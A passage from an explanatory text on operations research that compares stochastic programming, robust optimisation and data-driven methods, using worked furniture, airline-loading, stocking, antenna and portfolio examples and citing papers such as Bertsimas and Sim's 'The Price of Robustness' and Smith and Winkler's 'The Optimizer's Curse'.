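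But suppose the company has to buy materials and labour before it knows demand and can decide what to make afterwards. The best plan is to buy enough for 80 desks and 110 tables. If demand is low, the company makes 50 desks, 20 tables and 200 chairs. It has already paid for the materials and labour, so each chair brings in $10 at no further cost. Expected profit is $1,730. Without the chairs, the same purchases would earn only $1,130 on average. The chairs make it worthwhile to buy more, but a planner who solved each scenario separately would not include chairs in any of the plans.

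The best plan also depends on when the company learns the demand. If it must also decide on production before learning demand, it should make 50 desks and 110 tables, and its expected profit falls to $1,142. If it knew demand before buying anything, its profit would average $4,165.

Similarly, the farmer's best planting plan is not the best plan for any of the three kinds of weather, and the firm in Er and Liu's example should buy flexible capacity that no single forecast would justify. *A two-phase stochastic programming approach to biomass supply planning* (2018) reports the same pattern for plants that burn biomass to produce heat and power. Plans based on scenarios included option contracts for fuel, which plans based on expected values did not. The scenario plans cost an average of 0.80% less in one municipality and 1.03% less in another, and the paper attributes the saving to the options.

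### Right structure, wrong quantities

A mean plan with a large loss may still contain useful information. Many stochastic programs are too big to solve, so the mean plan is sometimes all a planner has. *Analyzing the quality of the expected value solution in stochastic programming* (Maggioni and Wallace, 2012) proposes tests for finding what is wrong with it.

In the skeleton test, the planner rules out everything the mean plan leaves at zero, such as suppliers it doesn't use, and optimises the remaining quantities over the full distribution. If the resulting plan is as good as the best plan, the mean plan had the right structure and only its quantities were wrong. In the upgrading test, the planner keeps everything in the mean plan and may only add to it. If the resulting plan loses nothing, the mean plan is a safe starting point. Both tests allow the planner to choose the mean plan unchanged,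 so the loss in each test is between zero and the value of the stochastic solution.

The table shows the results for three of their cases. In the first, the furniture company sets production before it knows demand. In the second, a cement producer in Sicily books trucks to bring in clinker, the main ingredient of cement, from up to four plants. In the third, a power company decides which generators to keep running for the next period.

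| Case | Loss from the mean plan | Loss in the skeleton test | Loss in the upgrading test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Furniture | 277 | 0 | 277 |
| Cement | about €57,500 | about €23,900 | 0 |
| Power | €12,400 | €12,400 | 0 |

The mean furniture plan has the right products, desks and tables, but it has 150 desks when 50 would be best. Adding to the plan cannot help, because it already has too many desks. In the cement case, a company that plans on the mean books 736 trucks from the two plants with the cheapest transport. The best plan keeps all of those trucks and adds more, for a total of 1,080, including 117 from a third plant.

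The power company's mean plan has the wrong structure. Mean demand for the next period is 300 megawatts, which four cheap generators can supply, so the plan shuts down all the expensive ones. But demand in every scenario is either at most 180 megawatts or at least 520, and when it is high, the company has to pay to restart generators. The best plan keeps three of the expensive generators running, and the upgrading test identifies them.

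A planner can also keep just one part of the mean plan and choose the rest afresh. Maggioni and Wallace tested this on a wireless network that searches a circular area for a moving device. The mean plan cost about 9% more than the best plan. Keeping only its centre cost 2.9% more than the best plan, while keeping only its radius cost 6.0% more, so the main fault was that the circle was too small.

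Both tests require solving a stochastic program, and measuring their losses also requires finding the best plan. When a problem is too large to solve, Maggioni and Wallace suggest running the tests on smaller versions and assuming that the same faults appear at full size. They acknowledge that this is a rule of thumb, since changing a single number can greatly change the value of the stochastic solution. If small versions of the cement problem kept passing the upgrading test, the company could treat the mean plan's bookings as a minimum and look for trucks to add.

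## What does planning for the worst case gain, and what does it cost?

Planning on a single number is most dangerous when the plan must satisfy a constraint. An airline can't fly an overloaded plane, for example, though it can tolerate a poor average profit. Robust optimisation requires the plan to satisfy its constraints for every outcome in an uncertainty set. The plan then still works when the data are somewhat wrong, but it usually earns less profit.

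### What small errors do to an optimal plan

Real plans often need this protection. In the experiment mentioned earlier, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2000), in *Robust solutions of Linear Programming problems contaminated with uncertain data*, found that tiny errors ruined 13 of 90 optimal plans from the NETLIB test library. They treated a coefficient such as 8.598819 as a measurement that might be slightly off, and a simple one such as 1 as exact. Six of the 13 plans violated a constraint by more than 100% of the required amount.

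*Robust Optimization* (Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski, 2009) examines one constraint in PILOT4, a problem with 1,000 variables. A weighted sum of quantities must be at least 23.4, and the optimal plan makes it exactly 23.4. If the weights are off by up to 0.1%, the sum can fall short by 105, or about 450% of the requirement. That would take every error going the wrong way at once, but random errors of the same size still broke the constraint half the time, and in 18% of cases the shortfall was more than 150% of the requirement.

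The sum is sensitive to small errors because large terms in it nearly cancel. One term is about +105,000 and another about −53,700, so a 0.1% error in the second changes the sum by 54. Optimal plans also tend to meet their constraints exactly, because slack usually costs money.

Making plans that could withstand errors of 0.1% worsened the objective by less than 1% in each of the NETLIB problems.

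### From an uncertainty set to a solvable problem

Suppose an airline is choosing crates for a plane with capacity b. A crate of type j has a listed weight aⱼ, and its true weight is aⱼ + ζⱼdⱼ, where dⱼ is the largest possible error and ζⱼ lies between −1 and 1. If the airline loads xⱼ crates of each type, and crates of one type share the same error, the plan must satisfy

Σ (aⱼ + ζⱼdⱼ)xⱼ ≤ b for every ζ in the uncertainty set.

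This is an infinite number of constraints, one for each possible combination of errors. But if the plan satisfies the one with the heaviest load, it satisfies them all. The airline can therefore replace them with a single constraint:

Σ aⱼxⱼ + (the largest possible value of Σ ζⱼdⱼxⱼ) ≤ b.

The second term is a safety margin whose size depends on the shape of the set. The last column of the table gives the margin for a load of 100 different crates, each with a listed weight of 100 kg and a possible error of 10 kg.

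| Set | Errors it allows | Safety margin | Margin for 100 crates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box | every ζⱼ anywhere from −1 to 1 | Σ dⱼxⱼ | 1,000 kg |
| Ellipsoid | Σ ζⱼ² ≤ Ω² | Ω · √(Σ dⱼ²xⱼ²) | 300 kg if Ω = 3 |
| Budget | every ζⱼ from −1 to 1, and Σ \|ζⱼ\| ≤ Γ | sum of the Γ largest dⱼxⱼ | 300 kg if Γ = 30 |

The box is Soyster's set from 1973, and planning for it means assuming that every crate is as heavy as it could be. In *Robust optimization*, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2002) argue that this is too pessimistic when the errors are random, because they are very unlikely to take their most dangerous values together. An ellipsoid leaves out the corners of the box, where many errors are extreme at once. The resulting problem contains a square root, so it is no longer a linear program. However, *Robust Solutions of Uncertain Linear Programs*, also by Ben-Tal and Nemirovski, shows that it is a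 conic quadratic program, which computers can also solve efficiently.

Bertsimas and Sim (2004), in *The Price of Robustness*, proposed the budget of uncertainty. The planner chooses a number Γ and assumes that at most Γ inputs go fully wrong together, without having to say which ones. Listing the possibilities would be hopeless, since there are about 3 × 10²⁵ ways to choose 30 crates out of 100. Instead, the planner can use a threshold z. For any z of at least zero, the sum of the Γ largest errors is no more than

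Γz + Σ max(dⱼxⱼ − z, 0),

and the two are equal when z is the Γth largest error. For example, take three crates with possible errors of 12, 8 and 5 kg and a budget of 2. The two largest errors add up to 20. With z = 8 the formula gives 16 + 4 = 20, and with z = 10 it gives 20 + 2 = 22.

The planner therefore adds z to the program as a new variable, along with a variable pⱼ for each crate, and requires

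Σ aⱼxⱼ + Γz + Σ pⱼ ≤ b, with pⱼ ≥ dⱼxⱼ − z, pⱼ ≥ 0 and z ≥ 0.

The load is safe if at least one value of z satisfies these constraints, and the solver looks for such a value while it chooses the crates. Everything is still linear, so the method also works for problems with whole-number decisions, such as whether to load a crate.

### How often can the constraint fail?

A plan with a budget of 30 is unprotected if 40 crates are too heavy and the rest are exactly right. Bertsimas and Sim proved a limit on how often such failures happen. If the n errors are independent, symmetric around zero and never larger than their stated limits, the plan violates the constraint with probability at most

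exp(−Γ² / 2n).

For 100 crates and a budget of 30, this bound is exp(−900/200) = exp(−4.5), or about 1.1%. The airline cuts its safety margin from 1,000 kg to 300 kg and accepts a risk of at most about 1 in 90 per flight. The ellipsoid has a similar bound, exp(−Ω²/2), which is also about 1.1% when Ω = 3.

The risk is low because independent errors mostly cancel. Suppose each crate is either 10 kg too heavy or 10 kg too light, with equal probability. For the total error to reach 300 kg, at least 65 of the 100 crates must be too heavy, which is as likely as getting 65 or more heads in 100 coin tosses, about 0.18%. Bertsimas and Sim also derive a sharper bound, which equals that probability in this example.

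Keeping the simple bound at 1.1% requires a budget of 3√n. With 10,000 inputs that is 300, or 3% of them, but with nine inputs it is all nine. The budget therefore saves most when many small errors add up, and a planner with only a few uncertain inputs gains little from it.

The bound can fail if the errors are correlated. If the airline weighed all the crates on the same faulty scale, they might all be 10 kg heavier than listed or all 10 kg lighter. Half the time, the load would then be 1,000 kg over its listed weight, far more than a 300 kg margin could cover. Even if the errors were correlated in this way on only one flight in ten and independent on the rest, the plane would be overloaded on at least 5% of flights.

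A planner who knows about the shared cause can include it in the uncertainty set. Ben-Tal and colleagues define these sets in terms of underlying disturbances, each of which can affect many inputs. Suppose the scale can add up to 5 kg to the error of every crate, and each crate also has a separate error of up to 5 kg. That makes 101 independent disturbances. The scale can shift the total by up to 500 kg, and each separate error can shift it by up to 5 kg, so a budget of 30 requires a margin of 500 + 29 × 5 = 645 kg. The bound is about 1.2%, close to its earlier value, but the margin has more than doubled.

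A systematic bias is just as harmful. If suppliers understate weights by an average of 4 kg, 100 crates will weigh on average 400 kg more than stated, and the excess will usually be larger than the 300 kg margin. The bound also applies to only one constraint at a time. With 50 such constraints, the probability that at least one fails could be as high as 55%. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski advise using arguments of this kind only when there are strong reasons to believe that the errors are random and that extreme ones are rare.

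### The price of protection

Bertsimas and Sim measured how much protection reduces the value of the load in a problem much like the airline's. The aim is to load as much value as possible from 200 items within a weight limit of 4,000. Each item has a value between 16 and 77 and a listed weight between 20 and 29, which may be off by up to 10%. The table shows how the value of the best load falls as the budget grows. The probabilities come from their sharper bound, except in the first row. A plan without protection uses almost all the capacity, so it is overweight about half the time.

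| Budget Γ | Chance of exceeding the weight limit | Value of the load | Loss of value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 50% | 5,592 | none |
| 2.8 | at most 45% | 5,585 | 0.13% |
| 36.8 | at most 0.57% | 5,506 | 1.5% |
| 82 | at most 0.0000005% | 5,408 | 3.3% |
| 200 | zero | 5,283 | 5.5% |

Giving up 1.5% of the value cuts the risk from about one in two to less than one in 170. Going from a budget of 82 to full protection gives up another 2.2% and removes only a risk that was already negligible. Full protection sacrifices fairly little value here because no weight can be off by more than 10%. The experiment satisfies the bound's assumptions by design, so it does not show how the plans would perform with correlated errors.

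Engineering offers more dramatic examples, because a design that isn't protected against small errors can be useless. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski designed an antenna made of 40 rings that should respond strongly to signals from a narrow range of directions and weakly to most others. They chose how much to amplify each ring's signal so that the strongest unwanted response was as small as possible while the wanted response stayed between 0.9 and 1. However, no real device reproduces those settings exactly.

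| Design | Unwanted response with exact settings | With random errors of up to 0.1% | With random errors of up to 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0.018 | 97 to 536 | 2,469 to 11,552 |
| Box | 0.110 | about 0.110 | 0.108 to 0.115 |
| Ellipsoid | 0.065 | 0.065 to 0.066 | 0.066 to 0.071 |

Without errors, the unprotected antenna is by far the best, but an error of one part in a thousand ruins it. Both robust designs withstand errors of that size, and the ellipsoid design's unwanted response is about 40% lower than the box design's. With errors of 2%, far larger than it was built for, the ellipsoid design missed the target range for the wanted response by at most 0.009.

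In another of their examples, a structure of thin bars had to carry a given load. A version that could also withstand small occasional loads from other directions bent only 0.2% more under the main load. In the worst case it hardly bent any further, while the standard design bent more than 3,000 times as far.

### Uncertainty sets and attitudes to risk

An uncertainty set doesn't include probabilities, but a planner who has a distribution can use it to build the set. Suppose the airline has ten complete records of the crates' weights, each equally likely to recur, and wants the average load in the three heaviest cases to stay within the plane's capacity. This average is the conditional value at risk, which is the average loss in the worst cases, here the worst 30%.

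The crates the airline loads determine which three records are worst, so a load passes the test exactly when it stays within capacity for the average of every group of three. The averages of the 120 groups, together with all the points between them, form an uncertainty set. Making a plan robust over this set is the same as limiting its conditional value at risk. With groups of one, the airline would be protecting itself against the worst record, and with a single group of ten it would be planning on the mean. The planner doesn't have to list the groups, because the threshold method for adding up the Γ largest errors also adds up the three largest loads.

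*Constructing uncertainty sets for robust linear optimization* extends this result from conditional value at risk to all coherent risk measures, a class that Artzner and colleagues defined in 1999. Such a measure must meet four conditions:

- A plan that never loses more than another cannot count as riskier.
- Adding a certain loss raises the risk by that amount.
- Doubling a position doubles its risk.
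- Combining two positions cannot create more risk than they have separately.

Each coherent risk measure, together with the possible values of the data, corresponds to an explicit uncertainty set. Conversely, Natarajan, Pachamanova and Sim (2009) show in *Constructing Risk Measures from Uncertainty Sets* that a properly defined uncertainty set produces a coherent risk measure.

Some popular uncertainty sets include impossible outcomes. When a planner scales an ellipsoid by the standard deviations of random errors, protecting against every outcome in it means keeping the mean loss plus Ω standard deviations within the limit, where Ω sets the ellipsoid's size. A free lottery ticket with a 1% chance of winning 100 has a mean loss of −1 and a standard deviation of about 10. With Ω = 3, the rule treats the ticket as a loss of about 29, although its owner can't lose anything. Restricting the ellipsoid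 to possible outcomes solves the problem.

In the stocking problem, a seller who maximises average profit over all days orders 200. A seller who cares only about average profit over the worst half of days should order 100, which earns an average of 500 on those days, compared with 300 for an order of 200. Over the worst 30% of days, the best order is 50, the same as when planning for the worst possible profit. Averaging over only the worst days is equivalent to averaging over all days with less favourable probabilities, which leads to the idea of planning for the worst case over distributions.

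### How far can a fixed plan be from the best one?

Robust plans in their basic form fix every decision in advance. *On the Power of Robust Solutions in Two-Stage Stochastic and Adaptive Optimization Problems* (Bertsimas and Goyal, 2010) compares such a plan with the best two-stage plan, whose planner knows the distribution and makes some decisions after seeing the outcome. It considers linear problems in which the uncertain numbers are requirements, such as demands, and no cost or quantity can be negative. If the uncertainty set and the distribution are symmetric around the same centre, the fixed robust plan costs at most twice the expected cost of the best two-stage plan.

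The proof for requirements uses the symmetry of the possible values around their centre, c. If c + e is possible, so is c − e. Since a requirement cannot be negative, e is at most c, and no requirement is higher than 2c. Buying twice what is needed to meet c therefore covers every case. The two-stage plan's average purchases must meet the average requirement, which is also c, so its expected cost is at least the lowest cost of meeting c. A fixed plan that doubles the cheapest purchases that meet c therefore costs at most twice as much as the two-stage plan is expected to cost.

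The bound cannot be improved. If demand is either 0 or 200 units with equal probability, a seller who can wait to see demand buys 100 units on average, while a seller who must buy in advance and serve everyone buys 200.

Without symmetry, the ratio can be much higher. Suppose the seller in the stocking problem must serve every customer and can buy at 2 per unit either before or after seeing demand. Buying afterwards costs 2 × 135 = 270 on average. Buying beforehand requires enough stock for the highest demand, which costs 2 × 400 = 800, almost three times as much. If the highest demand were 4,000, the costs would be 990 and 8,000. The mean would then be far below half the highest demand, so doubling a plan made for the mean would no longer cover the worst case.

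The shape of the set can cause the same problem. If exactly one of 100 clinics will need a dose of a drug, a planner who can wait until that clinic is known buys one dose, while a fixed plan puts a dose in every clinic and costs 100 times as much. The ratio equals the number of clinics, so it has no upper limit. The set isn't symmetric, because reflecting one of these outcomes through the set's centre would give a negative need at one clinic.

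Bertsimas and Goyal show that symmetry is not enough if costs are also uncertain. For example, ten suppliers might each charge either 0 or 2, independently and with equal probability. A buyer who waits to see the prices pays 2 only if all ten suppliers charge 2, so the expected cost is 2/1,024. A buyer who commits to one supplier in advance may have to pay 2.

Fixed plans compare better with adaptive ones if both are judged by their worst case. In the supplier example, even the buyer who waits may have to pay 2. Bertsimas and Goyal prove that with a symmetric set, the fixed plan's worst-case cost is at most four times that of the best adaptive plan, even when costs and requirements are both uncertain. With a box, the two plans have the same worst-case cost. If only demands are uncertain, for example, the box includes the case where every demand is at its maximum. The adaptive planner must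 also be able to meet that case, so waiting doesn't lower the worst-case cost.

### Is robust planning too cautious?

Critics of robust optimisation usually say that it sacrifices too much to guard against outcomes that hardly ever happen. Its defenders reply that the caution comes from the uncertainty set, the range of outcomes the plan guards against, which the planner chooses. In the antenna problem, the same method with a different set reduced the unwanted response by 40%. In the loading problem, a smaller budget of uncertainty recovered most of the lost value. Bertsimas (2011) describes this budget as a way for the designer to choose the trade-off between robustness and performance.

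Ben-Tal and colleagues also question whether stochastic programming is a realistic alternative, mainly the version that limits the probability of violating a constraint. This version is less cautious than planning for the worst case only if the data are really random, the planner can identify their distribution and a probabilistic guarantee is good enough. The coefficients in PILOT4 are fixed numbers that nobody has measured exactly, so it is unclear what their distribution would mean. Estimating a general distribution of many quantities can take an unrealistic number of observations. A probabilistic guarantee may not be enough for someone who has only one pension, even if the fund does well in most cases.

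Proponents of robust planning count some caution as an advantage. Engineers routinely make the parts of a bridge 30 to 50% thicker than their calculations require. A robust planner can add a similar margin by enlarging the set of outcomes the plan must withstand, whereas in a probability distribution, giving more weight to one danger means giving less to something else.

But the planner still has to choose the set. In the stocking problem, the seller gets the best guaranteed profit by ordering the lowest demand in the set. A set from 50 to 400 leads to an order of 50, and a set from 200 to 400 leads to an order of 200, which has the best expected profit. Demand is below 200 on seven days in ten, so no one would choose the second set by asking which demands are plausible. To find it, the seller would have to know the probabilities already, or try several sets on past data and keep the one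 whose orders earned the most.

A smaller set also leaves more outcomes without a guarantee, and the basic method puts no limit on how badly the plan can fail there. Ben-Tal and colleagues therefore describe an extension in which the plan satisfies the constraints inside the set and any violation outside it is limited in proportion to the distance from the set. The airline would then have no overload if the errors stay within the set, and a slight overload if they go slightly beyond it.

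## What happens when the predicted distribution is wrong?

A predictive distribution can give outcomes the wrong probabilities, just as an uncertainty set can leave out the outcome that occurs. In the stocking problem, the seller orders 200 because the forecast gives demands of 50, 100, 200 and 400 the probabilities 0.3, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. Suppose demand is actually lower, with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 and 0, or higher, with probabilities of 0.1, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.3. The table shows the average profit in each case.

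| Order | Reason for choosing it | Forecast correct | Demand lower than forecast | Demand higher than forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | best guaranteed profit | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| 100 | forecast median | 650 | 500 | 750 |
| 135 | forecast mean | 685 | 465 | 890 |
| 200 | best expected profit under the forecast | 750 | 400 | 1,150 |

When demand is lower than forecast, the ranking of the last three orders reverses. The seller who used the whole distribution expected to earn 750 but earns 400, no more than the most cautious seller.

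The forecast median of 100 does well because it happens to be the 0.8 quantile of the true distribution, so this doesn't show that a median is safer than a distribution. Ordering the true median, 50, would earn only 400. If demand is higher than forecast, ordering the forecast median earns 400 less than ordering 200.

When demand is lower than forecast, the seller overstocks because of an error in a single probability. Units beyond the first 100 are worth stocking only if the chance that demand exceeds 100 is above 0.2. The forecast chance was 0.3, but the true chance is 0.1.

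### The optimiser's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006) explain in *The Optimizer's Curse* why planners should expect some disappointment even if their estimates are right on average. A planner who picks the option with the highest estimated value tends to pick one whose estimate is too high.

Suppose two projects are both worth zero, and an analyst's estimate of each is 1 too high or 1 too low, with equal probability. Each estimate is unbiased, but the higher of the two is +1 unless both are too low. That happens a quarter of the time, so the higher estimate averages 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. With ten such projects, the highest estimate is almost always +1.

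In Smith and Winkler's example, three options, each worth zero, are estimated with normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85. With 30 options, it would average about 2.

The bias shrinks if one option is clearly better, because the planner then picks it for its real value and not because of a lucky error. If the true values of the three options are one standard deviation apart, the planner picks the best one 73% of the time and overestimates the chosen option by 0.54 on average. At a separation of two standard deviations, the average overestimate is 0.21. These overestimates come from Smith and Winkler's (2007) correction to their paper, which replaced figures that were too small, including 0.22 for the one-standard-deviation case.

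The usual remedy is to move each estimate towards the average value of such options. If true values have mean m and variance τ², an estimate's error has variance σ², and both are normally distributed, the corrected estimate is

m + (estimate − m) · τ² / (τ² + σ²).

For example, suppose projects are worth 0 on average, with a standard deviation of 3. One project has an estimate of 10 and another has an estimate of 6, with error standard deviations of 6 and 3 respectively. The corrected estimates are 2 and 3, so the second project is the better choice. If all the errors were equally large, the correction would lower the planner's expectations but leave the ranking unchanged.

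The planner also needs to know m and τ². According to the blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026), Smith and Winkler's paper and a 2007 article, *Evaluation of multilevel decision trees*, both use hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which can estimate these numbers from a whole group of options. But if either number is wrong, the corrected estimates will be wrong too.

### The same bias in plans made from samples

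A planner who optimises over sampled scenarios also picks the decision with the highest estimate. Let x* be the decision that is truly best. On any sample, the chosen decision scores at least as well as x*, because the planner could have chosen x*. Therefore, for n sampled outcomes Y₁ to Yₙ,

E[max over x of (1/n) Σ g(x, Yᵢ)] ≥ E[g(x*, Y)].

In later use, the chosen decision cannot do better on average than x*, so its sample score is too high on average. The real result is usually lower than that score.

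In the stocking problem, suppose the original forecast is correct but the seller doesn't know it. The seller records demand on n days, picks the order that would have earned the most on those days, and takes the smaller order in a tie. The best possible average profit is 750.

| Days recorded | Average profit of the chosen order on those days | Average profit afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,080 | 585 |
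| 2 | 981 | 641 |
| 5 | 820 | 673 |
| 10 | 785 | 697 |
| 100 | 750 | 748 |

After one day, the seller orders the amount customers wanted that day, so the order looks perfect when judged against that day's demand. After ten days, the seller still overestimates the order's earnings by 88.

Even so, ten days of records are enough for this method to beat ordering the average of past demand. As the order grows, expected profit rises more and more slowly and then falls, so random variation in the order around the true mean can only reduce expected profit. However many days the seller records, ordering the recorded average gives an expected profit of at most 685, the amount expected from ordering the true mean.

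### How much data is enough?

The figures in the table apply to one demand distribution, but a new shop may know nothing about its demand. Researchers have therefore looked for guarantees that hold for any distribution. They usually measure the cost of mismatch, which in the stocking problem is 8 for each unit short and 2 for each unit left over. The best order has an average mismatch cost of 330. An order with a 10% higher mismatch cost would earn an average profit of 717 instead of 750, about 96% of the optimum.

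Levi, Perakis and Uichanco (2015), in *The Data-Driven Newsvendor Problem*, derived a bound that depends on how spread out demand is and matches the accuracy that sample-based orders achieve in experiments. They also have a bound for a planner who knows nothing about the spread. With q as the quantile level of the best order, the probability that the extra cost exceeds a fraction ε is at most

2 · exp(−nε² · min(q, 1 − q) / (18 + 8ε)).

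For the stocking problem, where q is 0.8, this formula requires about 34,700 days of sales data, or 95 years, to keep the extra cost below 10% with 95% confidence.

In *How Big Should Your Data Really Be?*, Besbes and Mouchtaki (2021) showed that far less data is enough. They calculated the exact worst-case average extra cost over all demand distributions. The table shows how many samples keep this cost below a target when q is 0.9, meaning that a missing unit costs nine times as much as a leftover one.

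| Extra cost allowed | Samples needed according to the earlier bound | Samples needed by ordering what was best on past data | Samples needed by the best possible rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 5,088 | 21 | 14 |
| 20% | 7,780 | 23 | 19 |
| 15% | 13,530 | 42 | 25 |
| 10% | 29,762 | 71 | 50 |
| 5% | more than 100,000 | 210 | 161 |

The worst case is a product whose demand is either zero or one fixed amount. A planner who knows the distribution can have a very low mismatch cost, and picking the wrong demand is expensive, so the percentage lost is large. A distribution with a long tail is harder to learn, but its mismatch cost is high even for a planner who knows it, so the percentage is smaller.

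Besbes and Mouchtaki also found that more data can make sample-based orders worse. This happens in the stocking problem too, where a seller with eight recorded days earns an average profit of 686.8 afterwards and one with nine earns 685.3. With six to nine days, the order that would have earned the most on past data is the second-highest recorded demand, which tends to rise as days are added. At ten days the seller switches to the third-highest, and average profit jumps to 697. The best possible rule avoids such jumps by mixing two neighbouring values from the ranked list of past demands.

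In the worst case, the extra cost shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of samples, so halving it takes four times as much data. According to *Survey of Data-driven Newsvendor*, it can shrink faster for some classes of distributions, and in the fastest case doubling the data halves it.

All these results assume that past and future demand are independent draws from the same distribution. Besbes and Mouchtaki note that a year of weekly sales provides only tens of samples, and that demand may change over a longer period. If demand has fallen since the seller collected the data, as in the example at the start of this section, a longer record of old sales will only make the seller more confident in ordering 200.

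### Fitting a distribution or training the decision

With little data, a planner can assume that demand follows a familiar family of distributions and estimate only its parameters. For example, the seller might assume an exponential distribution, in which larger demands are less likely. Its 0.8 quantile is about 1.61 times its mean, so the seller would order about 1.61 times the average recorded demand.

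This family is wrong because the stocking problem has only four possible demands. With unlimited data, a seller who assumes it would order 217 and earn 733, which is 17 less than the best order earns. But the assumption helps when there are few records. After two days, this seller averages 648, compared with 641 for a seller who orders whatever would have been best on past data. After ten days, the averages are 707 and 697. After 100 days, they are about 730 and 748, so the assumption now reduces earnings.

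The seller could also keep the exponential family but choose the mean whose recommended order would have earned the most on past days, which is called direct training. Here it leads to the same order as using no family, since every order is the 0.8 quantile of some exponential distribution. The two methods differ when a few parameters determine many decisions.

Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues compared the three methods mathematically in *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation* (2023). They measured regret, here the gap in expected cost between the chosen decision and the best one. If the family contains the true distribution and there is plenty of data, fitting the distribution first is best, direct training comes second, and using no family is worst. The methods rank in the same order on the probability that regret exceeds any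 given threshold.

Fitting does better in this case because the standard method, maximum likelihood, extracts as much information about the parameters as a large sample allows. Direct training uses the data only through their effect on costs and ignores some of that information.

If the assumed family of distributions is wrong, the ranking of the three methods reverses. With enough data, the method that assumes no family approaches the best decision. The other two have a loss that more data doesn't remove, and this loss is at least as large for fitting as for direct training.

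Elmachtoub and colleagues illustrated this with a seller of five products. Demand for product j was normal with mean 3j and standard deviation 1, and each unit short cost five times as much as each unit left over. The seller knew that the means were proportional to j but had to estimate the factor of 3 from 10 to 50 samples. When the seller assumed the correct standard deviation, the methods ranked as the theory predicts for a correct family of distributions. When the seller instead assumed standard deviations of 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 for the five products, the ranking reversed.

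For the first product, the best order is about 4, but a seller who estimates the mean correctly and assumes a standard deviation of 5 will order about 7.8. Direct training can compensate by choosing a factor below 3, but the same factor sets the orders for all five products, so it can't correct them all at once. A seller who assumes no family of distributions sets each order separately.

The ranking changed gradually as the assumed standard deviations became less accurate. The 2023 theorems don't capture this, because in them the slightest error in the family is enough to reverse the ranking. Two later papers account for the gradual change.

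*Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization* (Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues, 2025) splits the regret into a permanent part and parts that shrink as the sample grows. Direct training is never worse than fitting on the permanent part. When the two methods converge to different parameters, direct training usually also approaches its limit faster, because it converges to the parameters with the lowest expected cost, where small errors barely change the cost. Fitting converges to parameters where the cost is still sloping, so the same errors matter more. Fitting can do better on the smallest part of the regret, and if the family of distributions is nearly right, it makes very large losses less likely.

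*The Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Data-Driven Optimization* (Lan, Liao and colleagues, 2025) compares the error in the family with the random error in the data. Fitting is best when the error in the family is much smaller, and using no family is best when it is much larger. When the two are similar, no method is always best. Decisions become less steady but also less biased as one moves from fitting to direct training to using no family. Direct training had the lowest regret in the paper's simulated stocking problems when the two errors were similar. In the exponential example, the family's error stays the same while the random error shrinks, so fitting does better after ten days but worse after 100.

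Lan and colleagues also identify errors in the distribution family that have almost no effect on the decision. These are errors where adjusting the family's parameters can closely reproduce the missing feature, so a planner can make a good decision without a perfect family.

Planners rarely know how wrong their chosen family of distributions is. They often try several and keep the one that best fits past data. Gonzalez-Hodar, Milz and Song (2025), in *Nonparametric Robust Comparison of Solutions under Input Uncertainty*, warn that the bias from a wrong family remains even with a large data set. They propose a method that assumes no family and reports every option they cannot distinguish from the best using the data. In their experiments, the resulting lists were shorter than those from a method that assumes a family, and more often included the best option.

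Using no family also creates a problem when conditions vary from day to day. Suppose the seller also records the temperature, and no two days have the same one. A rule that assigns each recorded temperature the demand seen that day would match the past data perfectly but give no guidance for a new temperature. The planner has to restrict the possible rules, so Elmachtoub and colleagues compare only fitting and direct training in this setting. Which method does better again depends on whether the family is right.

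### Equal portfolio weights

Investment provides a well-known test of whether optimisation is worth the effort when estimates are poor. An investor can estimate the average return, risk and correlations of many assets and calculate the portfolio that best balances return and risk, or ignore the data and put the same amount into each asset.

In *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification* (2009), DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal compared 14 portfolio optimisation models with equal weights on seven sets of returns. They repeatedly estimated each model on a window of past months and recorded how its portfolio performed afterwards. Several of the models included corrections for estimation error, but none of the 14 consistently beat equal weights on return relative to risk, the risk-free return an investor would accept instead, or the amount of trading required.

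Average returns are very hard to estimate. If an asset's monthly return has a standard deviation of 5%, an average estimated from ten years of data has a standard error of about 0.46% a month, or 5.5% a year. That error can easily exceed the real differences between assets, and an optimiser then puts the most money into assets whose past returns were high by luck. This is the optimiser's curse again. Equal weights are almost certainly not optimal, but they contain no estimation error. DeMiguel and colleagues calculated that, with parameters typical of US shares, standard optimisation would need about 3,000 months of data to beat equal weights for 25 assets, and about 6,000 months for 50.

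Kritzman, Page and Turkington replied in 2010 with *In Defense of Optimization*. They blamed the result on estimating average returns from short, recent periods, which can produce implausible forecasts. In their tests, optimised portfolios usually beat equally weighted ones when the forecasts came from longer histories or even from simple, plausible assumptions.

In *It's All in the Timing* (2012), Kirby and Ostdiek argued that the original test focused on portfolios with unusually high estimation risk and extreme trading. They found that optimisation often beat equal weights before trading costs, though these costs could cancel the gain. Two simpler strategies that traded less beat equal weights even when trading costs were high.

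In *Markowitz Meets Talmud* (2011), Tu and Zhou proposed putting part of the money into an optimised portfolio and the rest into equal weights, with the split depending on how reliable the estimates are. The combinations improved on the optimised portfolios and beat equal weights in most of their tests. None of these replies justifies optimising on a few years of average returns as if they were the true ones. Tu and Zhou's method limits the damage from bad estimates by moving the portfolio towards equal weights, while distributionally robust optimisation does so by planning for the worst of many distributions.

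## Can a plan guard against a wrong distribution without assuming the worst outcome?

A planner who distrusts a forecast can consider a whole family of distributions that might be true, and choose the decision that does best under the least favourable of them. This is distributionally robust optimisation. The planner chooses the x that maximises

the smallest value of E_P[g(x, Y)] over all distributions P in the family.

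The useful families of distributions lie between two extremes. If the family contains only one distribution, the rule is stochastic programming. If it contains every distribution over an uncertainty set, the rule becomes robust optimisation, because the least favourable distribution puts all its probability on the worst outcome.

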